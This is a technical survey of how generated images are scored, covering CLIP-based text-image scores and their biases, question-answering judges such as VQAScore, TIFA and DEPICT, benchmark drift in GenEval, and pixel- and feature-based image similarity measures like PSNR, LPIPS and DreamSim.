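In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) studied whether generated images are good material for training image classifiers. For each class, they generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and collected real ones from LAION-2B, the web dataset that generator was trained on. They then kept the 30% of each set with the highest CLIP similarity to a phrase like "a photo of a flute". On average, the remaining generated images scored as high as the real ones or higher. This suggests that CLIP-T doesn't measure how well an image shows what a text describes, because real photographs ought to be hard to beat on such a measure.

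The flutes are the clearest case. Three generated flutes that looked obviously wrong to people scored 0.285, 0.265 and 0.263, while a score of 0.249 put a real flute picture in the top 30% of real ones. Geng and colleagues had found the real ones by CLIP similarity to the picture or its caption, so they were not a careless sample.

The higher scores did not come with more accurate pictures. Training on 139,000 generated aircraft pictures raised a model's accuracy at naming aircraft types from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of real pictures raised it to 82.7%. Many generated planes had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels, which matters a lot for identifying an Airbus A320 but hardly affects whether a picture looks like "a photo of an Airbus A320".

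Part of the explanation may be that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text network to turn prompts into embeddings, so it learned to make images from the same representation of the text that CLIP-T compares them with. Asperti and colleagues suspect a similar shared bias in their own results. CLIP matched generated paintings to the requested style about as often as it matched museum paintings to their real style (up to 49% against up to 46%), although the generated styles looked unconvincing to the researchers. Neither study isolates the effect, which would require a comparison with generators that never used CLIP.

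Either way, a generator can score higher than real photographs on CLIP-T without depicting flutes better than the photographs do.

### Changes that should not matter

In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) took real photographs with one main object and captions such as "There is a bed." They changed either the picture or the wording in ways meant to preserve the match, and measured how much CLIPScore and four other scores shifted. The table gives the typical shift and how often the change reversed the ranking of two captioning systems whose CLIPScores differed by only 0.7%.

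| Change | Shift in score | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the picture top to bottom | up 6% to 8% | 28% |
| Move the object from top left to bottom right | up 7% to 9% | 36% |
| Rotate the picture by 10 degrees | 4% to 6% | 18% |
| Add "African" to the caption | down 7% | 16% for all cultural adjectives |
| Add "American" or "European" | up 1% | (same group) |
| Add "expensive" | down 6.2% | 12% for both price adjectives |
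| Add "cheap" | up 2% | (same group) |

The shifts for the picture changes cover all five scores, while those for the adjectives cover only CLIPScore. To check that the changes were harmless, three people looked at each of 480 pairs. In 97.3% of the pairs a majority found both versions acceptable, and in 96.6% a majority had no preference.

It seems defensible for a score to fall when a caption gains a word the photograph can't confirm, such as "expensive", but Agarwal and colleagues argue that a fair penalty would be the same for every unsupported adjective. A picture of an ordinary bed supports "American bed" no more than "African bed". They also found that the change in score for each adjective tracked how positive or negative the word is in CLIP's text embeddings (Spearman correlation about 0.7), so the score seems to depend partly on the tone of the words. The pattern held in captions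 that people had written naturally, where those with "African" scored about 5% lower than matched captions with "American" or "European".

For grading images, changes to the picture matter more than changes to the wording. Two generators given the same prompt both get its "expensive" penalty, so most of it should cancel when somebody compares them, though not if a developer uses one cut-off score for all prompts. A generator's habits of composition don't cancel, so one that tends to put its subject lower in the frame could gain on every prompt. Objects that took up a fairly large share of their frame also scored best, and very small or very large ones scored 6% to 9% lower. This may have helped the generated flutes, because a generator given a prompt about a flute will usually make it the main thing in the picture, while a photograph from the web may show it in somebody's hands at the back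 of an orchestra.

The paper's high percentages for reversed order come from a formula that counts reversals on single images. An average over thousands of prompts should be steadier, unless one system's images consistently differ from the other's in these same ways.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose correcting each score by measuring how much it moves under the harmless changes and subtracting a multiple of that amount. This reduced the typical shift from 6.8% to 3.1% for changes to the picture and from 3.4% to 2.2% for cultural adjectives. The correction covers only the kinds of change included in the measurement.

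### Long prompts

CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly fifty or sixty words of English. Software normally cuts off the rest, so if a long prompt describes the terrier in its first sentence and the striped cushion in its last, an image may get no credit for including the cushion.

The limit is a serious problem for detailed descriptions. In Gambetti and Han (2026), *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image–Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models*, the descriptions in one test set average about 134 words. SigLIP's limit in their tests was even lower, at 64 tokens. LongCLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts, takes 248, and JinaCLIP takes 8,192. Asperti and colleagues avoided the limit by having a language model shorten each prompt to 300 characters. The shortened prompts may have left out things that people took into account, which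 could explain some of the disagreement between CLIP and people in that study.

A longer limit does not deal with the narrow range of values. Gambetti and Han asked 60 people to rate how well 25 long descriptions fitted their images, on a scale that they then converted to run from 0 to 1. CLIPScore's Pearson correlation with the average ratings was 0.90, which sounds excellent. The line that best fitted the data was

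human rating = −0.35 + 4.54 × score

By that line, a rating of 0 ("nothing matches") corresponds to a score of about 0.08 and a rating of 1 ("everything matches") to about 0.30, a range of 0.22. A description that people consider half right scores about 0.19. A difference of 0.1 in human rating changes the score by only about 0.02, which is about 7% of a perfect match's score and roughly as much as CLIPScore gained when Agarwal and colleagues flipped pictures upside down.

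A long prompt that gets one detail of the image wrong could easily score as high as one that gets every detail right. Gambetti and Han call this a weakness of the score, but their data can hardly test it. Of their 25 descriptions, ten belonged to their images, ten were random mismatches, and only five had partial errors. A score can reach a correlation of 0.90 on such a set mostly by separating the matching descriptions from the random ones. Gambetti and Han describe this evidence as exploratory.

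The range is easier to fix than the order. Gambetti and Han passed JinaCLIP's similarity s through

σ(αs + β)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α and β are two constants fitted to matched and mismatched pairs. The average error against human ratings fell from 0.32 to 0.08. The correlation barely moved, from 0.92 to 0.93, and the order of the images could not change at all, because the function always rises with s. When the researchers also trained a layer on top of the embeddings, which brought the image and text clusters much closer together, the correlation fell to between 0.65 and 0.82. A narrower modality gap again failed to produce a better score.

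### Unfamiliar kinds of picture

CLIP learned from web images, and its similarity scores are less dependable for other kinds of images. Park, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Semantic Layouts*, consider the CLIP score reliable in most cases for everyday scenes like those in COCO, but they had trouble with Cityscapes, a set of 3,475 street scenes. When they gradually raised a diffusion model's guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, the score should have shown a steady trend, but it went up and down inconsistently.

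Their explanation is that street scenes differ too much from the images CLIP was trained on. OpenAI has not published those images, so they used COCO as a stand-in and plotted CLIP's average embedding for each of several image sets. ImageNet and a set of celebrity faces landed near COCO, while two sets of street scenes formed one separate cluster and two sets of digit images formed another.

The plot is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. The prompts were also odd, since they were bare lists such as "Poles, Sidewalks, People, Bicycles", and a model with so few training images may have responded erratically to the setting. Park and colleagues switched to counting how many of the listed things a separate network could find in the image, which also shows what is missing.

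### Where the score is still reasonable

CLIPScore was easier to justify when image generators were weaker. In 2023 Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, in *GENEVAL*, collected 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images. Two thirds of the images came from the generators Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL, and the rest from a search of web images. They compared people's verdicts of right or wrong with those from CLIPScore and from their own method, GenEval, which uses an object detector to look for the requested objects. To turn CLIPScore's number into a verdict, they chose the cut-off for each type of prompt that agreed best with people. This makes CLIPScore look better than it would in practice, since a user with no human labels could not choose the cut-offs that way.

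CLIPScore matched human judgments on 80% of images and GenEval on 83%, while two people agreed with each other on 88%. CLIPScore was slightly ahead of GenEval on prompts for a single object or for one object of a given colour. It was 22 points behind on prompts for a specific number of objects, a gap that an average over many easy prompts can hide.

CLIP-T is still suitable for those simple prompts. It can detect whether the main subject is present, and it can do so for millions of images, which makes it useful as a first filter. Geng and colleagues, despite their criticism, note that filtering generated images by CLIP score improves the classifiers trained on them. A sudden drop in the score on a fixed set of short prompts can also be an early sign that a training run has gone wrong.

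CLIP-T is a poor way to choose between two good generators whose scores differ by a few percent. It is also a poor reward for training a generator, which could raise its score through composition alone. Anyone who publishes a CLIP-T figure should give the version of CLIP, the multiplier, any words added before the prompt and the share of prompts over the token limit. The version matters most, because without it readers cannot compare the figure with one from another paper.

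## Comparing the image with its prompt by asking questions about it

CLIP-T compresses a whole picture into one embedding, so it can miss how many objects there are and which colour belongs to which object. The methods in this section either check the picture for particular things or turn the prompt into a question for a vision-language model. They need more computing than CLIP-T, and their accuracy is limited by how well the checking model recognises what is in the picture.

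My example throughout is the prompt "two black cats and no dog". Image A shows two black cats, and image B shows the same two cats with a dog beside them. A good image-text score is higher for A.

### Object detectors with rules

GenEval, which Ghosh and colleagues compared with CLIPScore, relies on an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it recognises and gives the box a name and a confidence score. GenEval's 553 prompts all come from six templates, such as "a photo of [NUMBER] [OBJECT]s", so a short program can determine what each picture should contain. The templates ask for one object, two objects, two to four of the same object, an object of a given colour, two objects in a given relative position, or two objects with a given colour for each.

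The program keeps every box with a confidence above 0.3, but raises this threshold to 0.9 for counting, because the detector tends to add doubtful extra boxes when a picture contains several objects of one kind. To check "left of" or "above", it compares the centres of two boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. To check a colour, it cuts the object out, paints the background grey and uses CLIP to choose among the colour names. An image counts as correct only if it passes every check, and the program reports which check failed.

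For the cats, the program would need two cat boxes, the colour black for both, and no dog box. GenEval has no negated prompts, but one more rule would cover the dog. Every new kind of request needs its own rule, though, and the detector must have a label for every object. GenEval's objects all come from the 80 kinds labelled in COCO.

Simple rules can also reject correct images. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a suitcase under a table, where the bounding boxes overlap so much that the position rule would probably mark a correct image wrong. Ghosh and colleagues found that overlapping objects of the same kind can merge into a single box, and that clip art confuses the detector.

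### One question about the whole prompt

A vision-language model needs no templates. VQAScore, which Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, introduced, puts the whole prompt into one question and reads off how likely the model is to answer "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no.")

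Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85 for image A and 0.30 for image B. The question contains the words "no dog", so the model processes the negation along with the rest of the sentence.

The probability of "yes" is more useful than the answer, partly because some models answer "yes" too readily. LLaVA-1.5, an open model of the time, answered "yes" to 80% of a set of questions whose correct answer was "no". If such a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for an image that matches the prompt and 0.70 for one that doesn't, it answers "yes" to both, but the probabilities still rank the images correctly.

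Lin and colleagues tested VQAScore on Winoground, a set of 400 examples with two images and two captions each. The two captions use the same words in a different order, the kind of difference that CLIP misses. An example counts as solved only if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other, and each caption scores higher with its own image. People solve 85.5% of the examples, and random scores would solve 16.7%. CLIPScore solved 7.8%, and VQAScore solved 46.0% with a model that Lin and colleagues had trained. By October 2026, Ramos, Silva and colleagues had reached 75.5% in *DEPICT* by putting the same question to Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba.

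VQAScore gives no reason for its number. A score of 0.30 could mean a dog, a third cat or a grey cat.

### Many small questions

TIFA, from 2023, breaks the prompt up instead. A language model writes questions with expected answers, such as "How many cats are there?" (two) and "What colour are the cats?" (black). A vision-language model then answers them from the image, and the score is the share of its answers âᵢ that match the expected answers aᵢ:

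TIFA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

DSG (Davidsonian Scene Graph) splits the prompt into small facts and turns each into a yes-or-no question. It also records which questions depend on others. For example, a question about the colour of the cats only makes sense if the image contains cats. The answer to every question is meant to be "yes" if the image matches the prompt.

Splitting a prompt into questions can lose details that distinguish it from a similar prompt. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", one of DSG's questions was whether "the someone" was talking on the phone. The answer would still be yes if the two people's moods were swapped. When Ramos and colleagues applied DSG's splitting method to Winoground, 13% of the caption pairs produced identical sets of questions, so the answers cannot distinguish the captions in those pairs.

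Kamath and colleagues designed the Soft-TIFA score for their GenEval 2 benchmark. The benchmark's prompts come from templates, so the questions do too, with one for each object, attribute, number and relation. Soft-TIFA averages the probabilities that the model answering the questions gives to the expected answers.

One of their example prompts, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", gives seven questions. In one generated image, the numbers of bicycles and cows were both wrong. The question-answering model gave the two expected numbers probabilities of almost zero and the other five expected answers 0.99 each. The arithmetic mean is 0.71, which is close to the share of the prompt that the image matches. The geometric mean (multiply the seven probabilities and take the seventh root) is 0.01, because even one very low probability pulls it down. It estimates whether the image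 matches the whole prompt.

Kamath and colleagues had people label images for GenEval 2 and measured how often a score ranks a correct image above an incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the rate was 94.5% for the geometric version of Soft-TIFA, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. With GPT-4o as the judge, VQAScore was slightly ahead of Soft-TIFA, at 91.2% to 90.6%, so the advantage of asking small questions depends on the judge.

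Soft-TIFA's scores gave a good ordering but were not accurate as percentages. People judged that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 31.0% of the prompts entirely right, while Soft-TIFA gave it 44.6. On verbs such as "chasing", Soft-TIFA gave four leading generators an average of 31.4, much lower than the 65.0 people gave them.

### When the right answer is "no"

GenEval 2 has no negated prompts. To use Soft-TIFA's rule on ordinary prompts, Ramos and colleagues had a language model write the questions and expected "yes" every time, as DSG does. They told the language model to ask whether something is there, so "no dog" normally becomes "Is there a dog?". The table gives made-up probabilities of "yes" for the cats. The first column of numbers is for a model given the prompt but no image.

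| Question | From the prompt alone | From image A (correct) | From image B (with a dog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there cats? | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Are there exactly two cats? | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Are the cats black? | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Is there a dog? | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

Averaging the image columns gives 0.72 for A and 0.96 for B. A is the correct image, but it scores lower because it has no dog. The geometric mean widens the gap, with 0.40 for A and 0.96 for B.

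DEPICT, the score that Ramos and colleagues propose, has the same model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone. It then computes the probability that the two answers agree. Write pᵥ and pₜ for the probabilities of "yes" from the image and from the prompt, and qᵥ and qₜ for the probabilities of "no". The agreement on one question is

a = pᵥ pₜ + qᵥ qₜ

If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1, the dog question gives image A 0.03 × 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.95. Image B gets 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.04. Without the term for "no", both images would get almost nothing for the dog question and would tie at 0.70 overall.

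DEPICT also weights each question by how firmly the prompt settles it:

w = |pₜ − qₜ|

All four questions here have a weight of 0.96. A question that the prompt doesn't answer, such as "Are the cats indoors?", might get 0.5 for both "yes" and "no" from the prompt, so its weight would be zero. The weighted average of the agreements is 0.94 for A and 0.71 for B. DEPICT's final score is halfway between this average and VQAScore.

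| Score | Image A (correct) | Image B (with a dog) |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Soft-TIFA's rule, expecting "yes" | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Agreement rule | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| DEPICT | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The same reversal occurs on real data. NegBench pairs each of 5,914 COCO photographs with four captions, and a score is right when it ranks the correct caption highest. Some correct captions are plain statements, some are negations such as "a kitchen with no people", and some mix the two. With Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, Soft-TIFA's rule was right 19% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing, and the agreement rule was right 88% of the time. When the correct caption was a pure negation, Soft-TIFA's rule was right 2.6% of the time and the agreement rule 87.0%.

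VQAScore, which asks a single question, reached 84.4% on those pure negations without the agreement rule. The rule therefore fixes a problem specific to asking many questions.

NegBench tests models on choosing the best caption for a real photograph, but the fault also appears with generated images. On GenAI-Bench prompts that contain a negation, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.06 for Soft-TIFA's rule, 0.53 for VQAScore and 0.60 for DEPICT.

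### The judge matters more than the rule

Ramos and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings on three sets of generated images. All the scores in the table used Qwen3.5-27B except CLIPScore, whose figures come from earlier publications.

| Score | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 |
| Soft-TIFA's rule | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 |
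| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

DEPICT has the highest correlation in each column, but its lead over the next best score is statistically clear only on GenAI-Bench, where it is 0.022 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.028). CLIPScore is far behind in every column.

Changing the judge makes a bigger difference. With the same question, VQAScore's correlation on GenAI-Bench was 0.553 when the judge was the model Lin and colleagues used in 2024, 0.628 with Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.698 with Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same size, reached only 0.659, so the newest model isn't always the best judge. A published VQAScore therefore means little unless the paper names the judge, just as a CLIP-T score means little without the version of CLIP.

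The two halves of DEPICT make different mistakes, which is presumably why combining them helps. They disagreed on 19% of the image pairs in GenAI-Bench. On those pairs the single question was right 53% of the time, the small questions 47% and the combination 60%. DEPICT is slower, though, at about 0.49 seconds per image on one high-end graphics card, compared with 0.10 for VQAScore.

Letting the judge reason before it answers had mixed effects. Accuracy on Winoground rose from 74.5% to 80.0%, but on a subset of GenAI-Bench the correlation fell from 0.727 to 0.677, because reasoning pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1 and produced ties.

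Agreement between the two answers can also be misleading because both come from the same model. If the model strongly associates cats with sofas, it may report a sofa that isn't in the image and also read one into the prompt. Ramos and colleagues suggest using a different model for each answer. This would not prevent errors in recognizing what an image shows. In one of their failures, the judge handled the negation correctly but detected a bottle in a photograph without one, so DEPICT ranked the correct caption, which said there was no bottle, third out of four.

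### Captioning the image and comparing two texts

The last approach is to caption the generated image. PUNC has a vision-language model write the caption, then compares it with the prompt. Comparing two texts avoids the gap between image and text embeddings. Ghosh and colleagues also mention older scores that caption the image and compare the caption with human captions by matching words.

The caption writer chooses what to mention, which may differ from what the prompt asked for. A caption for image A might be "Two black cats sleep on a red rug". Nobody would add that there is no dog, so the caption can't be used to check that part of the prompt. The prompt allowed extra details such as the sleeping and the rug, but a comparison that penalises unmatched words would count them against the image.

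Simple word matching would even score the wrong image higher. The caption for image A contains three of the prompt's six words, while a caption for image B such as "Two black cats and a dog on a red rug" contains five. Comparing meanings instead of words should reduce the problem, but only if the comparison handles "no dog" correctly, which was also the difficulty with the fixed "yes".

### How GenEval went out of date

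Kamath and colleagues checked whether GenEval still agreed with people. They used each of eight generators released from 2022 to 2025 to make one image for each of the 553 prompts. For the six generators whose training included expanded prompts, they also made a set of images from longer, rewritten versions of the prompts. Three people judged every image, for a total of 23,226 annotations, and the researchers used the majority judgment. The table covers the original prompts.

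| Generator | GenEval's score | People's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | +2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | −3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | −5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | −7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | −10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | −8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | −17.7 |

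GenEval's error was about 3 points or less for the generators from 2022 and 2023, but 17.7 points for Gemini. Papers in this field often report gains of 2 or 3 points. GenEval also ranked Gemini behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it narrowly first.

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to the detector, which was trained on COCO photographs. COCO's toothbrushes are usually in a bathroom or in somebody's hand. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled it a bird, probably because COCO often shows birds in the sky. It also failed to find the dining table in a good picture of one, because COCO's tables usually have chairs or people around them.

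Unfamiliar pictures are probably not the whole explanation. Suppose the detector gives the wrong verdict on a fixed share e of images, whether they are good or bad. If people accept a share h of a generator's images, GenEval accepts h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e, so its error is

e(1 − 2h)

The detector's mistakes cancel for a weak generator with h near one half, but for a strong generator nearly all of them are rejections of good images. GenEval agreed with people 83% of the time at its release, which suggests an error rate e of 0.17. The formula then gives +2.6 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1, very close to the real error, and −14.7 for Gemini. On images where all the raters agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time, and an e of 0.09 gives −7.8 for Gemini. So between 8 and 15 points of Gemini's 17.7-point error could have appeared even if the detector had not become less accurate.

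Either way, a test whose judge is wrong this often cannot rank generators that get nearly everything right. GenEval has also become too easy. On the rewritten prompts, people accepted 94.8% to 96.7% of the images from the four strongest generators. GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts with three to ten parts each, and people judged that the best generator got 35.8% of them entirely right.

Replacing the detector with a vision-language model does not remove the problem. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three Qwen models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each model separated correct from incorrect images well for generators older than itself and less well for newer ones. The measure they used doesn't depend on how many images are correct, so the formula above can't explain this decline. Newer generators may just make subtler mistakes, though. Soft-TIFA declined less,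 possibly because a small question is easier to answer about an unfamiliar picture, but Kamath and colleagues warn that it could drift the same way over a longer period.

### How often the judges agree with people

*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide whether an image meets each of several listed requirements. The researchers checked Gemini's decisions on 1,200 cases from ten generators, with five people judging each case. Gemini agreed with the majority 86% of the time, GPT-5.6 87% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 76%. Individual people agreed with the majority of the other four 94.8% of the time.

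These figures overstate how well the judges did, because most of the images met the requirement. People said "yes" in about 83% of the cases, so a judge that always said "yes" would have scored 83%, well ahead of Qwen. The cases that people failed show the judges' errors more clearly. Of these roughly 208 cases, Gemini passed 73 (35%), GPT-5.6 passed 68 and Qwen passed 128.

The ranking of the generators was much more accurate. Gemini's order of the ten had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the human order, and even Qwen's reached 0.90. One reason is that the human scores ranged widely, from 60.8 to 94.2. But each score is based on only 120 cases and has an uncertainty of about 3 points, and neighbours in the ranking were often closer than that. Gemini ranked FLUX.2-dev sixth, while people ranked it fourth.

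Just over half of Gemini's disagreements with people involved several conditions at once, or relations and actions. It was right 90% of the time on style and 80% on logical reasoning, where people also agreed with each other least. Some requirements depend on knowing what a named place or animal looks like, and showing the judge reference images as well can help with those.

Very precise prompts are harder still to check images against. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 of them, such as a boat's compass whose needle points at the setting sun, or 23 dice that add up to 131. On 117 questions of this kind, a vision-language model's direct answers matched people's only 68.4% of the time.

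To fix this, they add a step called grounding, which marks the evidence on the image before any counting or measuring. For the dice, the program draws a box around each one. For the compass, it extends the line of the needle and traces the outline of the sun. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checks each mark, for example whether the line really lies along the needle, and the program tries again if a mark fails. Once the marks pass, a fixed script counts the boxes, adds up the dice or tests whether the line meets the sun. On the same 117 questions, agreement with people rose to 91.5%.

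This method resembles GenEval's boxes and rules, except that a general model checks the boxes and each prompt has its own script. It takes about 60 model queries per image. If the marks still fail after the last attempt, Hu and colleagues leave the task out of the generator's average. Weaker generators had more tasks left out, with a Spearman correlation of −0.92 between the share left out and the score. A picture can fail because its objects overlap, which may not be a fault, or because the generator drew something unrecognisable, which is a fault. Leaving out the unrecognisable pictures probably makes weak generators look somewhat better than they are.

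## Comparing the image with one reference image

Image-image scores differ in what they compare. *ChartE3* (2026), a benchmark for editing charts, reports PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, CLIP similarity and DINO similarity. PSNR and SSIM compare pixels, while the other three compare features that neural networks extract from the images. Another score, DreamSim, combines several embeddings.

### Pixels: PSNR and SSIM

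PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) starts from the mean squared error, or MSE, which is the average squared difference between pixels in the same position. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

The unit is the decibel, and higher means closer. An MSE of 0.01 gives 20 dB, and halving the error adds about 3 dB.

The formula compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same place. Suppose the cushion behind the terrier has black and white stripes one pixel wide, so that a row of it reads 0, 1, 0, 1. If a generator draws the same cushion one pixel to the right, the row reads 1, 0, 1, 0. Every pixel is wrong, so the MSE is 1 and the PSNR is 0 dB. A plain grey cushion (0.5 everywhere) has an MSE of 0.25 and a PSNR of 6 dB, so it scores better than the correct stripes shifted by one pixel.

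SSIM (structural similarity index) compares small windows of the two images by average brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, σ₁₂ is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images get 1. A slightly brighter copy scores only a little lower, because only the first factor changes. But the windows still have to line up, so the shifted stripes get about −1. The grey cushion gets about 0, so it ranks above the stripes, as it does with PSNR.

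MSE and PSNR can penalize a swapped object less than a shifted image. If the terrier fills 5% of the photograph and a cat that replaces it differs from it by 0.2 at every pixel, the MSE is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 and the PSNR is 27 dB. A faithful copy shifted far enough to give an MSE of 0.01 has a PSNR of only 20 dB.

*MS-GS* (2025), a paper on rebuilding three-dimensional scenes from a few photographs, tests this directly. When the researchers moved an image by a few pixels, its PSNR and SSIM scores dropped steeply, while its DreamSim score barely changed. When they added a patch of blur and strengthened it, the DreamSim score steadily worsened, as the other scores did. *ChatVis* (2025), a paper on scientific graphics, describes the same problem with small changes of colour scheme.

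### Features at every position: LPIPS

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compared images inside a neural network instead. Their measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), runs both images through a network such as AlexNet, which learned to classify photographs. At each layer the network produces a list of numbers for every position in the image. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, subtracts the two lists, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and adds up the squares. It averages the result over positions and sums over layers:

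d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗᵢⱼ − y′ₗᵢⱼ)‖²

In this formula, l is the layer, i and j give the position, Hₗ and Wₗ are the layer's height and width, and wₗ holds the weights. A lower number means the images are more similar.

The weights come from human choices. Zhang and colleagues took patches of 64 by 64 pixels, distorted each in two ways and asked people which version was closer to the original. Two raters agreed with each other 73.9% of the time. Three classification networks agreed with raters 67.0% to 68.9% of the time before any tuning, against 63.2% for plain pixel distance and 63.1% for SSIM. (The 73.9% isn't an upper limit. If four out of five people choose the same patch, two random raters agree 68% of the time, but a measure that picks the majority's choice gets 80%.)

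Tuning added little in the most important case, the outputs of real programs for sharpening, colouring and similar jobs. The untuned networks reached 62.6% to 65.0% there, and the learned weights added 0.3 to 1.5 points. The networks and SSIM differed most clearly on blur. SSIM often scored a blurred patch as close to the original when a network scored it as far away.

Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to keep the subject of the picture from affecting people's judgments. Their data therefore can't show how LPIPS scores an image of a cat when the reference shows a terrier. An earlier study cited in *CLPIPS* found that measures such as LPIPS agree only moderately with people on whole generated images. In *CLPIPS*, participants rewrote prompts to recreate target images and then ranked their attempts. Refitting only the weights of LPIPS to such rankings made its order match people's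 more closely.

### Whole-image embeddings: CLIP-I and DINO similarity

CLIP-I and DINO similarity discard position and compare one vector per image. The definition in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) is the average cosine similarity over N pairs of images:

CLIP-I = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(f(reference imageᵢ), f(generated imageᵢ))

where f is CLIP's image network. DINO similarity uses the same formula with a DINO network. A shift of a few pixels should hardly matter to either, because each embedding summarises the whole picture. The same summary can hide which object is where, and people still dispute whether CLIP's image-image distances mean much at all.

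The name "DINO similarity" covers more than one computation. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) uses the original DINO and takes a single summary vector from the network. *One Model for All* (2025), a paper on virtual clothes fitting, averages DINOv2's vectors for all the patches of an image. CLIP-I has the same problem, since *One Model for All* uses a small version of CLIP and *ChartE3* uses a large one. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same network and extract the vector in the same way.

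### DreamSim and the comparison with people

Fu and colleagues wanted a measure for differences in pose, layout and the number of items, which fall between a blurred patch and a change of subject. They generated 100,000 sets of three images with Stable Diffusion, using one prompt per set in the form "An image of a [category]". One image in each set served as the reference, and people chose which of the other two was more similar to it. After ten rounds of voting, they kept only the 20,019 sets on which all the votes agreed.

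DreamSim joins the embeddings from CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open copy of CLIP) and DINO into one long vector f, and the distance is

d(x, x′) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))

The researchers then adjusted under 1% of the networks' parameters with the loss

max(0, 0.05 − (d_rejected − d_chosen))

which falls to zero once the image that people chose is closer to the reference than the other by at least 0.05.

The table gives each measure's agreement with people on sets that Fu and colleagues had kept out of training. The last column uses random COCO photographs and gives how often the measure picked the same photograph as a simple colour comparison, where 50% is chance.

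| Measure | Agreement with people | Agreement with colour comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 57.1% | not tested |
| SSIM | 57.3% | not tested |
| LPIPS | 70.7% | 65.3% |
| CLIP | 83.1% | not tested |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6% | 54.1% |
| DINO | 90.1% | 55.8% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 58.4% |

PSNR and SSIM do barely better than chance here. LPIPS depends heavily on colour, and when Fu and colleagues used it to search for similar pictures, the results often matched the background colour and little else. OpenCLIP's results often matched the type of object but not its appearance. DreamSim falls in between. Flipping the reference image left to right changed few of its choices, while removing colour, shading or structure changed more. Replacing the foreground with noise also had a larger effect than replacing the background.

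DreamSim also did well on texture in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026). Two crops from the same photograph of a texture differ at almost every pixel but look alike. The test was whether a measure rates such crops as closer to each other than to a generated imitation. DreamSim did so more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS, another measure based on network features.

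The 96.2% needs some caution because the test left out four fifths of the original sets and kept only those with an obvious answer. Tuning also lowered agreement with people on a separate dataset about which kinds of object are alike. Although tuning made the measure better at comparing appearance, it may have made it slightly worse at detecting a change in the kind of object, such as a dog replaced by a cat.

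### Similar in which respect

Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. People can reasonably choose either, depending on whether they attend to colour or shape, so a single similarity score can't settle the question. To build a test that takes this into account, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, collected about a million judgments on roughly 25,000 sets of three generated images. For each set, people chose the odd one out in a named respect, such as lighting, pose or background, and the answer could change with the respect.

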